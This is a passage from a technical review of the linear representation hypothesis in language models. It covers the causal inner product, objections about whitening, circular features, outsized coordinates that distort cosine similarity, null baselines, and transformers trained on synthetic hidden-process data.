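Let λ be the activation from which the model predicts the next word, and γ(y) the unembedding of the word y. The probability of y is proportional to exp(λ·γ(y)), so the odds of one word against another depend only on the offset between their unembeddings:

log (P(queen) / P(king)) = λ·(γ(queen) − γ(king))

Under this definition, a concept has a linear representation if each of its offsets is a positive multiple, α·r, of a single vector r. The value of α can vary between word pairs, but it must be positive because an offset from "queen" to "king" belongs to the opposite concept. The log odds then equal α(λ·r), so the same direction r can be used to measure gender in the context for any pair of words. r therefore works as a probe without training. A trained probe could also pick up accidental correlations, for instance if French text were disproportionately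 about men, but r does not.

To change the model's output, one adds a multiple of a second vector, w, to λ. Adding c·w raises the log odds of "queen" over "king" by cα(w·r). It also changes the log odds of "roi" over "king" by a multiple of w·r′, where r′ is the direction for language. A clean intervention on gender therefore needs w·r to be positive and the dot product of w with the direction for every other separable concept, including language, to be zero. In general, w and r point in different directions.

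### The causal inner product

Cosines between these vectors can change even when the model's predictions don't. Multiplying every unembedding by an invertible matrix and every context vector by the transpose of that matrix's inverse leaves all the products λ·γ(y), and therefore all the predictions, the same. Training depends only on the predictions, so it doesn't favor any one of these versions of the model. In the four-word example, the English and French gender offsets had a cosine of 0.6. Doubling the third coordinate, which carries the interaction, lowers the cosine to 0, and halving it raises the cosine to 0.88. Only exactly parallel offsets keep the same cosine in every version.

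Park and colleagues therefore look for a different way of measuring angles, called a causal inner product, that makes separable concepts perpendicular. To find one, they assume that the values of two separable concepts are uncorrelated across words drawn at random from the vocabulary. For example, knowing that a word is French helps little in predicting whether it refers to a man or a woman.

Let C be the covariance matrix of the unembeddings over the whole vocabulary, and define the inner product of two directions r and r′ as rᵀC⁻¹r′. The matching intervention vectors are w = C⁻¹r and w′ = C⁻¹r′. The gender and language readings of a random word y are w·γ(y) and w′·γ(y), and their covariance is wᵀCw′ = rᵀC⁻¹r′. Two concepts are therefore perpendicular under this inner product exactly when their readings are uncorrelated. The assumption leaves a free scale for each concept, and Park and colleagues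 take the simplest choice.

Taking ordinary dot products after whitening gives the same result. Whitening stretches and squeezes the space until the vocabulary has equal spread in every direction, and it makes a concept's reading and intervention directions the same. The causal inner product has the same value in every equivalent version of the model, because C changes along with the unembeddings.

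### Tests on 27 concepts

Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts, taking most of their word pairs from BATS. The concepts include verb forms, plurals, capital letters, countries and their capitals, and four pairs of languages. The study used only words that are a single token in Llama 2, because only those have their own unembedding. This excluded words like "princess", which the model splits into "prin" and "cess", and left between 4 and 63 pairs per concept.

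"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" projects each word pair's offset, the difference between the two words' vectors, onto the average offset of the concept's other pairs. The average excludes the pair being tested because including it would inflate the result. As a baseline, the paper also projects the differences between 100,000 random pairs of words. For 26 of the 27 concepts, the true offsets aligned with the average much better than the random ones did. The exception was thing-to-part, as in "bus" and "seats".

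Random pairs are a weak baseline, though, because comparing against them does not show whether the pairing matters. Unlike Fournier and colleagues, Park and colleagues did not run a shuffling test, so their results for country-to-capital and thing-to-colour could mean only that the two classes of words lie in different regions, as was mostly the case for such relations in word2vec.

The concept directions also worked for probing and intervention. The French-to-Spanish direction, which came from word pairs alone, separated passages of French and Spanish Wikipedia, but the male-to-female direction did not. Adding the gender vector to the context "Long live the" made "queen" the most likely next word and eventually pushed "king" out of the top five. The intervention raised the odds of "queen" over "king" without changing those of "King" over "king".

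Most pairs of concepts were nearly perpendicular under the causal inner product. The ordinary dot product gave similar results in Llama 2, which surprised the researchers, but in Google's Gemma-2B only the causal inner product separated the concepts.

### The whitening objection

In a follow-up, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) extend the theory to concepts with no natural opposite, such as being an animal. The theory represents each of these concepts as a vector, and a category such as "mammal, bird or fish" as a polytope with one corner per member. They also prove that a hierarchy implies right angles, so the step from "animal" to "mammal" should be perpendicular to the vector for "animal". They tested the theory in Gemma and Llama 3 on more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a hand-built database of word meanings.

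*Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models* argues that these right angles would appear anyway. Running the published code on five nonsense categories, each a list of about a hundred unrelated objects, produced the same perpendicular directions and polytopes. "Joy" came out perpendicular to "sadness", though one would expect opposites to have a negative cosine. The geometry also appeared when random numbers replaced the model's trained unembeddings.

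The reason is easiest to see when there are about as many dimensions as words. If "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" were the entire vocabulary, whitening would double the third coordinate and turn the distorted square into a regular tetrahedron. The four words can be split into two pairs in three ways, and the directions of these splits would then be perpendicular to each other, whatever the words meant.

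Hierarchies behave the same way. If whitening has made all word vectors perpendicular, with length 1, and a category's vector is the average of its members' vectors, then the vector for a category of n words has a squared length of 1/n. The vector for any subcategory of those words also has a dot product of 1/n with the parent category's vector, so the difference between the two vectors is perpendicular to the parent's vector, whatever the words mean.

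Real models have more words than dimensions (32,000 against 4,096 in Llama 2), so whitening cannot make all words exactly perpendicular. But even random directions in n dimensions have cosines of about 1/√n, or 0.022 in Gemma-2B, so a cosine near zero is evidence of separability only if it is clearly smaller than the cosine between random directions.

Lee and colleagues describe one reply, which relies on a contrast they consider trivial. The step from "animal" to "mammal" is perpendicular to "animal", while the step from a random vector v to "mammal" is not perpendicular to v. The dot product of v with "mammal" is about zero, so its dot product with "mammal" minus v is about −‖v‖², which is far from zero whatever the model has learned.

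The objection seems right about perpendicularity, and it also affects later work. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) applies the causal inner product to pairs of languages and interprets near-zero values as a sign that the concepts are separable. Only clear departures from zero are informative, and even some of those arise just because two offsets share a word. The offsets from "accept" to "accepts" and from "accept" to "accepted" would have a cosine of about 0.5 even if the word vectors were random.

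The objection does not apply to the leave-one-out result, however. With random unembeddings, the offset from "king" to "queen" is unrelated to the offset from "man" to "woman", so no concept would pass. Whitening can't create parallel offsets where there were none. In the four-word vocabulary, it makes the gender offsets less parallel, lowering their cosine from 0.6 to 0. The Llama 2 results therefore support shared directions for many concepts, but provide much less evidence about the angles between them.

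### Longer words, other layers

The 2023 definition covers only concepts that a single token can express. In *Frame Representation Hypothesis*, Valois, Souza and colleagues (2024) find that single-token words make up less than 1% of the entries in a multilingual WordNet for most models. They represent a longer word as an ordered list of its tokens' unembeddings. The order matters because Gemma 2 builds "admit" from "ad" and "mit", and the Spanish "mitad" (half) from the same tokens reversed. They represent a concept as an average over the lists for words that share it. The method requires the vectors in each list to be linearly independent, which holds for over 99% of words. This is weak support for the theory, because a handful of vectors in thousands of dimensions will almost always be independent.

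Some concepts can't be captured by a pair of words. For example, no single token makes "The earth is flat" untrue. Word pairs can also be ambiguous. In *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, Nguyen and Leng (2025) note that "king" and "queen" could also represent a step down in a deck of cards. They instead use pairs of prompts, such as a truthful and an untruthful one, and take the difference between their activations at a chosen layer. They scale each difference to length 1 and add them up to get the concept's direction. They prove that this is the best estimate if the differences scatter evenly around one direction. But they assume that such a direction exists, and the method would produce a vector even if the differences were unrelated.

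Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, builds concepts by combining attributes. Each attribute, such as "can fly", has a direction and a threshold, which together divide the space in two. "Bird" is the region that meets the thresholds for flying, feathers and laying eggs, and "eagle" is a smaller region inside it that also meets the threshold for "can hunt". Any table of objects and yes-or-no attributes gives a consistent hierarchy, so the empirical question is whether a model's vectors reproduce the right table. Xiong reports that they do for five WordNet domains, using tables filled in by another language model, GPT-4o. Like LRCos, the construction needs only a boundary for each attribute, not parallel offsets.

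The proofs of Park and colleagues apply only to the last layer. Lee and colleagues point out that the same is true of *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024), which derives concept directions from the training objective. In the middle layers, where researchers do most of their probing and steering, the evidence for these directions is purely experimental.

It also depends on picking the right variable. One example in the survey is a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes that classified the stone on a square as black or white were right only 62 to 75% of the time, which looks like a failure of the hypothesis. Accuracy rose to 99% when the probes instead classified the stone as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent.

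### Which versions count as the same

Equivalent versions of a model give different cosines, and this affects more than the last layer. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that a claim about a representation is incomplete until it specifies which changes of coordinates leave the representation the same. They consider three sets of changes, each contained in the one before:

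- Under any invertible linear map plus a shift, parallel lines stay parallel and flat subspaces keep their dimension, but angles and lengths can change.
- Under rotations, reflections, uniform scaling and shifts, angles and cosines keep their values too.
- Under rotations, reflections and shifts alone, lengths and distances are also fixed.

Exactly parallel offsets remain parallel under all three sets of changes, and an interaction component that is exactly zero remains zero. The first set does not preserve a parallelism score of 0.6 or the one-ninth share of the variation that the interaction accounts for.

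A model's architecture determines which transformations leave its behaviour unchanged, so the largest set of transformations isn't always the relevant one. An attention head selects what to copy by multiplying query vectors with key vectors. Transforming the queries by any invertible matrix and undoing it in the keys does not change the model's behaviour, so the cosine between two queries depends on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. This transformation does not change the residual stream, so it is not a reason to reject cosines there.

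Offsets and probes also respond differently to a change of coordinates. If a matrix A is applied to the activations, an offset v becomes Av, while a probe's weights must be multiplied by the transpose of A⁻¹ to give the same readings. Yao and colleagues conclude that a probe and a steering vector are different objects, even though both are lists of the same length, and that taking a cosine between them requires assuming an inner product. The causal inner product provides one at the last layer. At other layers, researchers mostly use the ordinary dot product without saying why.

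### Circles

The clearest counterexamples to the strong version are features that need more than one dimension. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud et al., 2024) calls a feature irreducible if no rotation splits it into parts that are independent or never occur together. Points on a circle are irreducible because one coordinate constrains the other, whereas latitude and longitude can be split into two independent numbers.

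To search for such features, they used sparse autoencoders, networks that approximate an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. They grouped similar directions and looked at the activations each group reconstructed. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each lay on a circle in order. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months.

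They then asked models questions such as what day is two days from Monday. Mistral 7B got 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions right, and Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143. To test whether the models used the circle, the researchers moved the activation to another day's position on it and replaced everything else with its average over the prompts. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as swapping in the entire activation from a question about the other day. GPT-2 has the circles too but got only 8 weekday questions right, so having a circle doesn't imply that a model can calculate with it.

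No single offset can mean "one day later", because adding the same nonzero offset seven times can't lead back to the starting day. On an evenly spaced circle, the step from Monday to Tuesday has a cosine of 0.62 with the step from Tuesday to Wednesday, and the average cosine over all pairs of different steps is −0.17. A parallelism score would miss this structure, even though it is regular. The offset for a variable that interacts with the day can also change direction from day to day. In Mistral 7B, "very early on Monday" lies towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" towards Tuesday, so the offset from early to late points along the circle, in a different direction for each day.

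Engels and colleagues still call these features linear because each lies in a flat, low-dimensional subspace. Lee and colleagues list other shapes, such as spirals for numbers in addition problems. They also cite work that found linear structure for relations whose words often occur together, such as country and capital, but not for those whose words occur together less often, such as company and chief executive.

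### Overlapping axes

Some concepts have directions that are not perpendicular to those of related concepts, even where the concepts can vary independently. Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, built 32 axes, such as beautiful–ugly and soft–hard, from activations in the lower and middle layers of two Llama 3 models. Each axis is the average of ten offsets between antonyms. They compared the axes with a survey in which 1,750 people in the US rated 360 words on the same scales.

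The words' positions along each axis correlated with the human ratings at between 0.3 and more than 0.8. The cosines between the axes also tracked the correlations between the scales in the survey. If the axes were all perpendicular, any three components would account for about 9% of their variance. The first three accounted for more than 45% in the 3-billion-parameter model and more than 33% in the 70-billion-parameter model. A few outsized coordinates can distort raw cosines in these layers, but they seem unlikely to reproduce human associations.

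The overlap affects the model's behaviour. When the researchers pushed the activation for a word such as "piano" towards "beautiful", the model also became more likely to describe it as soft. The size of these side effects correlated with the cosine between the axes. Both the side effects and the intended effects were weaker in the larger model.

The correlation between beauty and softness across words seems to conflict with the theory behind the causal inner product, which assumes that separable concepts are uncorrelated over the vocabulary. The two concepts are separable because a thing can be beautiful and hard. Whitening would tend to remove such correlations, and with them some of the structure that Kozlowski and Boutyline found.

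Overlap alone does not make offsets less parallel. As with the slanted parallelogram, a model could have a parallelism score of 1 for softness and a softness probe that still fails on beautiful things.

### Shifts caused by context

A change of context also produces an offset, which may or may not be the same for every word. In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) put about 1,000 words into a neutral sentence ("Thinking of the following concept:") and into five others that drew attention to, for example, a word's sensory properties or the feelings it evokes. They measured how far and in what direction each word's activation moved in 23 models.

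They conclude that no single direction dominates the shifts. The first principal component, the direction along which the shifts vary most, accounted for only 7.3 to 14.6% of their variance. The remaining variation was systematic, with abstract words deviating more from the average direction than concrete ones and words with many close neighbours in meaning shifting less.

But principal component analysis normally subtracts the average first, so a shift common to all words would not show up in that percentage. Another of their measures suggests that such a common shift exists. The mean squared angle between a word's shift and the average direction was 0.43 to 0.75 square radians, or a typical angle of 38 to 50 degrees, whereas unrelated directions would be about 90 degrees apart. By the same arithmetic as for the offset concentration score, roughly 40 to 60% of a typical shift's squared length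 is common to all words, more than for plurals or verb endings in word2vec. The shifts are therefore partly parallel, with a large remainder that is specific to each word and spread over many dimensions. Steering with a single vector would capture only the common part.

Hu and colleagues also found that the pattern of shifts carries over between models. To predict a word's shift in one model, they found the words that shifted similarly to it in another model and averaged those words' shifts in the first. The predictions were significantly better than chance.

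### The same offset in different models

Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, compared offsets across 44 models, 25 for images and 19 for text. Each model has its own coordinates, so they reduced every model's vectors to the same number of dimensions, whitened them, and found the rotation or reflection that best aligned two models on some of the inputs. On the remaining inputs, they computed the cosine between matching offsets, such as the offset from "dog" to "cat" in Llama and in Gemma. They also compared the positions of single concepts, and repeated both measurements with photographs and their captions.

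| Models compared | Concepts, offsets | Concepts, positions | Photos and captions, offsets | Photos and captions, positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two language models | 0.91 | 0.36 | 0.73 | 0.36 |
| Two image models | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| One of each | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

Offsets agree better than positions in every row. Part of the gap comes from the method, because Shang and colleagues add each model's overall average back before comparing positions. The rotation doesn't match those averages, but they cancel in the offsets. The level of agreement between offsets is therefore better evidence than the gap. Whitening alone can produce impressive geometry, so the essential control is untrained networks, whose offsets had cosines near zero.

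The agreement does not depend on the models being similar in size. Llama 3 8B and the much smaller Bloomz-560M reached 0.61 on captions. Image and text models also agree when the image model learned without captions. DINO, which learned from images alone, scored 0.306 with Llama 3 8B, close to the 0.311 for CLIP, which learned from images with captions.

These figures compare one offset across two models, whereas a parallelism score compares two offsets within one model, so either can be high without the other being high. If "queen" had the same extra component in two models, beyond being female and royal, the offsets from "king" to "queen" would match perfectly across the models but would not have to be parallel to the offset from "man" to "woman" in either one.

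## A few outsized coordinates that distort similarity scores

Most of the evidence so far consists of cosine similarities, which large coordinates affect more than small ones. In many language models, a few coordinates have values tens or thousands of times larger than the rest, and these can determine whether two activations, or two offsets, look parallel.

### The cosine of unrelated words

The first sign of the problem was that unrelated words had high cosine similarities. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, drew random words from different sentences and averaged the cosines between their activations at each layer of BERT, GPT-2 and ELMo, an older recurrent network. The average would be about 0 if activations pointed evenly in all directions. In GPT-2 it was roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and close to 1 in the last layer, and it was clearly above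 0 in almost every layer of BERT and ELMo. This uneven spread of directions is called anisotropy.

Ethayarajh's remedy was to subtract the average cosine of random words from every other cosine. This brings the average for random words to zero but doesn't correct the scale. Suppose activations have 768 coordinates, as in GPT-2 and BERT, and one coordinate equals 60 for every token while the other 767 vary independently around zero with a variance of 1. Two unrelated activations then have a dot product of about 60² = 3,600 and a squared length of about 3,600 + 767 = 4,367, so their cosine is about 0.82. If the other 767 coordinates of two related activations have a cosine of 0.5, their full cosine is 0.91, and subtracting 0.82 leaves only 0.09.

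Centring subtracts the average activation from both vectors before computing the cosine. This sets the constant coordinate to zero and recovers the correct values, 0 and 0.5.

A constant coordinate compresses the cosines without changing their order much, so tasks that need only a ranking can still work. In *Assessing the Impact of Anisotropy in Neural Representations of Speech*, Rosina Fernandez, Guillaume and Wisniewski (2025) searched 1,000 Spanish recordings for spoken words by comparing raw activations of a speech model. Among the five best matches for a word, 69% contained it, against 28% with standard acoustic features. The search still worked in the last layers, where nearly all cosines were the same. The compression does distort parallelism scores, because researchers interpret the value itself rather than a ranking.

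### Splitting the cosine by coordinate

The cosine similarity of two vectors u and v is a sum with one term per coordinate, uᵢvᵢ/(‖u‖‖v‖), so we can calculate how much each coordinate contributes. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, did this for 500,000 random pairs of Wikipedia tokens at every layer of GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. They also deleted the coordinates that contributed most, recomputed the cosines, and measured how much of the variation in the original cosines the new ones explained.

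| Model and layer | Average cosine | Share from the top coordinate | Variation explained without the top one | Variation explained without the top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76% | 82% | 23% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88% | 5% | 5% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66% | 57% | 30% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 12% | 15% |
| Word2vec | 0.130 | 3% | 99.8% | 99.3% |
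| GloVe | 0.104 | 10.5% | 98.7% | 95.4% |

Timkey and van Schijndel call these coordinates rogue dimensions. The static embeddings have none, so the word2vec results on analogies are not affected.

The GPT-2 row shows two ways a coordinate can be rogue. The top coordinate produces most of the average cosine, but deleting it hardly changes which pairs have high cosines, so it behaves much like the constant 60. The next two, whose values vary widely from token to token, add little to the average, but deleting them as well removes most of the original pattern of high and low cosines. In BERT, a single coordinate has both effects.

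These coordinates had also led researchers to underrate the last layers. Earlier work had found that cosines in the last layers barely matched people's ratings of word similarity, and some concluded that these layers specialize in prediction and lose word meaning. Timkey and van Schijndel compared cosines with human ratings for 4,577 word pairs, using each word's average activation over a few hundred sentences. Standardizing the activations, by subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, improved the agreement in every layer of all four models except BERT's early layers. The last layers then did about as well as the middle ones, or better. Subtracting the mean alone was enough in most cases, but not in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the rogue coordinates have very high variance.

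### An offset that only looks parallel

High variance in a coordinate is a more serious problem for concept geometry than a large constant value, because the constant cancels when one activation is subtracted from another, while the variation remains in the offset.

Suppose the first coordinate rises by 30 from the first member of every pair to the second, and the other 767 coordinates of each offset are unrelated noise with a variance of 1. The dot product of two offsets is about 900 and each has a squared length of about 900 + 767 = 1,667, so their cosine is about 0.54. That is well above the 0.3 for word2vec on inflection, although only one of the 768 coordinates changes consistently across pairs. Centring leaves the offsets unchanged, because it subtracts the same vector from both members of a pair. If the first coordinate has a standard deviation of 30 in ordinary text and the others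 have 1, standardizing reduces the cosine to about 0.001.

*Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) measured how much of the variance of sentence vectors lies in the largest coordinate, and found 41% in GPT-2. Across 19 models, this share correlated at 0.95 with how far cosine fell behind measures that limit the influence of large coordinates, such as rank correlation. Without GPT-2, an outlier, the correlation was 0.91.

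### Where the outsized values come from

Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, found that models that read and predict characters or bytes are at least as anisotropic as models with larger vocabularies. Character and byte models have almost no rare tokens, so this result is evidence against the first explanation for anisotropy. According to that explanation, rare tokens are almost never the right prediction, so training keeps pushing their vectors in one direction, and the activations drift along with them. Transformers for speech and many for images were also anisotropic, while most convolutional image networks were not.

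Godey and colleagues suspect that self-attention, which scores one position against another by the dot product of a query and a key, causes anisotropy. When they added the same vector to all the inputs of an untrained BERT layer, attention concentrated on fewer tokens. In saved checkpoints from BERT's training, the average query and the average key drifted towards the same direction in early layers and towards opposite directions in late ones. Both changes make the scores larger in magnitude and the attention sharper. Anisotropy may therefore be a by-product of learning sharp attention, but the evidence from training comes from a single BERT run.

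Drift would explain a shared mean but not why so much of it falls on a single coordinate. Normalization is a plausible reason. Before each step, a transformer rescales the activation and multiplies each coordinate by its own learned weight, which sets individual coordinates apart from other directions.

Massive activations are a narrower phenomenon, in which a few coordinates take enormous values on a few tokens, usually including the first. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced them in Llama and Qwen models to one or two early feed-forward blocks, the parts of a layer that process each position separately. For the affected coordinates, such a block computes roughly

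output ≈ λ·(s·h)²

where h is the normalized input, s is a fixed direction and λ is very large. All the affected coordinates share nearly the same s, so they spike together and in fixed proportions. In Llama 2 7B the spike appears in the second of 32 layers and persists in the residual stream until the 31st, where another block adds the same values with the opposite sign.

*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that the spike in Qwen3-4B starts in the seventh layer, after which the first token's activation points in nearly the same direction whatever the text. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) narrowed the trigger to one coordinate of the feed-forward block's input.

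### Models of 2025 and 2026

Outsized values are still common in recent open models, but their size varies enormously. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, ran the same 5,000 texts through 24 models. They counted a value as massive if it exceeded 100 and was more than 1,000 times the median for that token, and they found at least one in 20 of the models. The largest value in the layer they examined was 696,320 in Gemma 3 27B, 43,008 in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, and 167 in Qwen3.5-27B. Model size alone does not explain the differences, since Qwen3.5-27B is about as large as Gemma 3 27B.

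Changes to attention can shrink these values. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) multiplies attention's output by a learned gate, so a head can contribute little without focusing on an irrelevant token. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reports that one version of this gate cut the average largest activation from about 1,053 to 94. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) found the same effect in two smaller models.

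Other redesigns have failed to remove the spikes. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) gave models a separate, protected channel for their answers, to test whether overloading the residual stream caused the spikes. The spikes reappeared inside the new channel.

A spike on the first token does not distort concept offsets measured at the last token of a prompt, but averaging over a whole sentence includes the spike. The largest value in Qwen2.5-7B is 13,248, so a 20-token sentence that includes it once would have an average of more than 660 in that coordinate.

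### Effects on each measure

A shared mean has little effect on most measures of geometry. It cancels in the parallelism score (PS), and a linear classifier's threshold can offset it, so CCGP and shattering dimensionality (SD) hardly change. Intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to describe a cloud of activations locally, depends on distances between points, which a shared mean doesn't change. The mean does matter when principal components are computed without centring. In the example with the coordinate fixed at 60, the first component would hold 82% of the total squared length, even though the activations vary in 767 other directions.

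A high-variance coordinate affects all four measures. It produces the false PS of 0.54 above. Its effect on CCGP depends on the classifier. Suppose a concept moves activations by 5 along some ordinary direction, and an unrelated coordinate has a standard deviation of 30 while the rest have 1. A probe that points from one group's average to the other's, with 50 examples per group, will typically pick up a spurious difference of about 6 on the noisy coordinate, since 30 × √(2/50) = 6. The probe is then right on about 53% of new examples, compared with about 95% without that coordinate or after standardizing. A classifier that learns to discount noisy coordinates, as logistic regression can, loses less accuracy. SD is affected in the same way because it averages decoding accuracies.

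How much an outsized coordinate changes the estimated dimension depends on the estimator. A common global estimator, the participation ratio, is (Σv)²/Σv², where the v are the variances along the principal components. With 768 equal variances it is 768, but if one variance is 900 times the others, it falls to 3.4. Parupudi reports a value of about two for GPT-2. Estimates based on nearest neighbours should be less affected, since close neighbours already have similar values on the dominant coordinate.

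Standardizing corrects most of this distortion if the standard deviations come from a large sample of ordinary text. If they come from only the conditions under study, standardizing also scales down the variation due to the concept itself. In the four-word example, standardizing over the four words alone has the same effect as whitening them and lowers the PS for gender from 0.6 to 0. Standardizing also can't correct for a dominant direction spread evenly over many coordinates, because it rescales them all alike.

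Removing the top principal components deals with such directions but can also discard meaningful ones. Parupudi removed the top ten components from each model. In the nine models with a dominant coordinate, the correlation between cosine similarity and human judgements rose from 0.32 to 0.42. In the other ten models, it fell by 0.014 because their leading directions carried meaning.

Whitening is the most drastic correction because it equalizes the variance in every direction. The participation ratio then always equals the full number of dimensions, so it is uninformative. Tiny interactions become as large as the concepts. In the four-word example with g = 0.05, whitening the four points lowers the cosine between the gender offsets from 0.995 to 0. Whitening the averages of eight conditions makes them all equally far apart, which sets the PS to 0 for every dichotomy. As with the causal inner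 product, right angles found after whitening can result from the method.

All of these corrections are linear maps apart from a shift, so exactly parallel offsets stay parallel unless the correction removes their direction altogether.

### Whether the coordinates do real work

One objection to all these corrections is that they discard something the model needs. *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (Macocco, Graichen and colleagues, 2025) examines last-layer coordinates that are extreme on at least half of all inputs, unlike massive activations, which are confined to particular tokens. Eight models each had between 4 and 38 of these coordinates. Setting them to zero cut next-word accuracy from 43% to 34% in Pythia-12B and from 50% to 32% in Qwen-14B, while zeroing the same number of random coordinates changed it by at most 0.1 percentage points. They raise the scores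 of frequent words such as "the". In Pythia-12B, 36 of them contribute about as much to those scores as the other 5,084 coordinates combined.

The effect is not universal. Accuracy fell by less than half a point in OPT-13B and Gemma-9B. Timkey and van Schijndel had earlier found that zeroing the coordinates that dominate cosine similarity in GPT-2 and XLNet barely changed the models' predictions.

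Massive activations may also have a function. Sun and colleagues describe them as acting like parameters, since they give certain tokens a nearly constant activation that attention heads can use. But the same researchers found that a model can predict text equally well without them. Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, report that massive activations emerge in training as models become harder to mislead with small changes to the token embeddings.

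*Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence against treating anisotropy itself as a defect. A perfectly even spread is not always compatible with clusters, and concentrating variance in a few directions may help a large network generalize.

The objection is a good reason to keep these coordinates in a working model, but a much weaker reason to include them when computing cosine similarity. If a coordinate encodes word frequency, then the unembedding offsets from "same" to "sameness" and from "able" to "unable" will share a component on it, because both go from a common word to a rarer one. The model uses that component, but it isn't evidence of a shared direction for derivation. It is safer to report scores with and without the correction, and to treat a concept direction as established only if both sets of scores support it.

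### Null comparisons

Rogue coordinates also make a high PS more likely by chance. Two random directions in 768 dimensions have a cosine of about 0.036 in absolute value, so a PS of 0.5 would normally be strong evidence of parallelism. But if one outsized coordinate moves up or down by 30 at random in each of four pairs, it moves the same way in all four one time in eight, and the PS is then 0.54. The method of Bernardi and colleagues, which reassigns condition labels to trials separately for each neuron, accounts for this if applied to a model's coordinates. It keeps each coordinate's variance, so the shuffled scores include the extra spread that the outsized coordinate causes.

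The pairing consistency score shuffles the pairs, which tests something else. If the second word of every pair is 30 higher on one coordinate, the shuffled offsets also have a cosine of about 0.54, so the score is about 0.5.

Comparing the concept's score with scores for random dichotomies of the same items shows whether the concept stands out. As with the monkey recordings, these dichotomies overlap too much to give a proper significance level. But if a meaningless split of the conditions scores as high as the split by gender, the gender score mostly reflects something other than gender.

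Transferred classifiers need a two-sided test. In *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position*, a classifier trained on neural activity to tell left from right for a person's own position was then tested on prey positions. Its accuracy was 0.73 for the prey the person had chosen and 0.32 for the prey they had not chosen, both far outside the range obtained with shuffled labels. The lower figure means the same axis carries the unchosen prey's position in reverse, which a test for above-chance accuracy would miss.

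Claims that two sets of directions overlap or are perpendicular need a comparison with random subspaces that have the same number of dimensions. A random ten-dimensional subspace of a 768-dimensional space contains, on average, about 1.3% of a vector's squared length. Houghton and colleagues find the chance level for each effect they measure by projecting it onto 200 random subspaces of the same size. Parupudi made a similar comparison for deletion. Removing the top ten principal components eliminated 87% of the advantage that other similarity measures had over cosine, while removing ten random directions eliminated 10%.

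However, random subspaces are too easy a baseline to beat in raw activations. In the second example, one coordinate holds 54% of an offset's squared length, but would hold only 0.13% of a random direction's. Two unrelated concepts that both move this coordinate would therefore seem to overlap hundreds of times more than chance. Houghton and colleagues avoid this by first dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation.

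Shuffling the labels cannot reveal that a coordinate tracks something correlated with the concept. Timkey and van Schijndel found that rogue coordinates often respond to full stops and to the first position in a text. If all the French prompts ended in a full stop and the English ones did not, the language offsets would be parallel on a coordinate that responds to full stops, and would pass a test against reshuffled labels. Matching the prompts on punctuation and length prevents this, and recomputing the score without the largest coordinates shows how much the score depended on them.

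## Transformers trained on data with known independent factors

Matched prompts remove the correlations a researcher thinks of, but nobody knows all the variables behind ordinary text. Shai and colleagues avoid this problem by generating the training data themselves. They combine five hidden processes into one stream of tokens, train small transformers to predict the next token, and check whether the activations represent the five processes separately.

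### Beliefs about hidden states

Three of the five processes are hidden Markov models, each with three hidden states and three symbols. At every step, the process stays in its state with probability 0.7 or moves to one of the other two. It then emits a symbol, which matches its current state with probability 0.6.

An observer of the symbols can't be sure of the state but can work out the probability of each possible state. This set of probabilities is the belief state. If the observer starts with equal probabilities, seeing the first symbol once changes the belief state to (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). The belief state contains everything in the past that helps to predict the future, so an ideal predictor has to track it. Its three probabilities add up to 1, so two numbers determine it.

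The other two processes each emit one of four symbols at each step. No finite-state hidden Markov model can generate them, but an observer again needs only two numbers to predict later symbols.

Shai and colleagues merge the symbols that five processes emit at each step into a single token. There are 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 432 possible tokens, numbered arbitrarily, so a token's number doesn't indicate which five symbols it stands for. The transformer can discover the five processes only from the statistics of the sequences.

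### Joint and factored codes

A joint code has one coordinate for each combination of hidden states. The coordinates add up to 1, so representing five processes with three states each takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions. A factored code gives each process's belief state its own subspace, perpendicular to the others, and takes 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions.

For example, suppose there are two processes with two states each, and let p and q be the probabilities that the first and second are in state 1. The factored code is the point (p, q) in a square. The joint code consists of the four products pq, p(1 − q), (1 − p)q and (1 − p)(1 − q), which vary in three dimensions. When the observer is certain of both states, the joint code puts the four combinations at the corners of a regular tetrahedron, like the random arrangement in the four-word example. Its parallelism score is then 0 for both variables, while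 the factored code's is 1.

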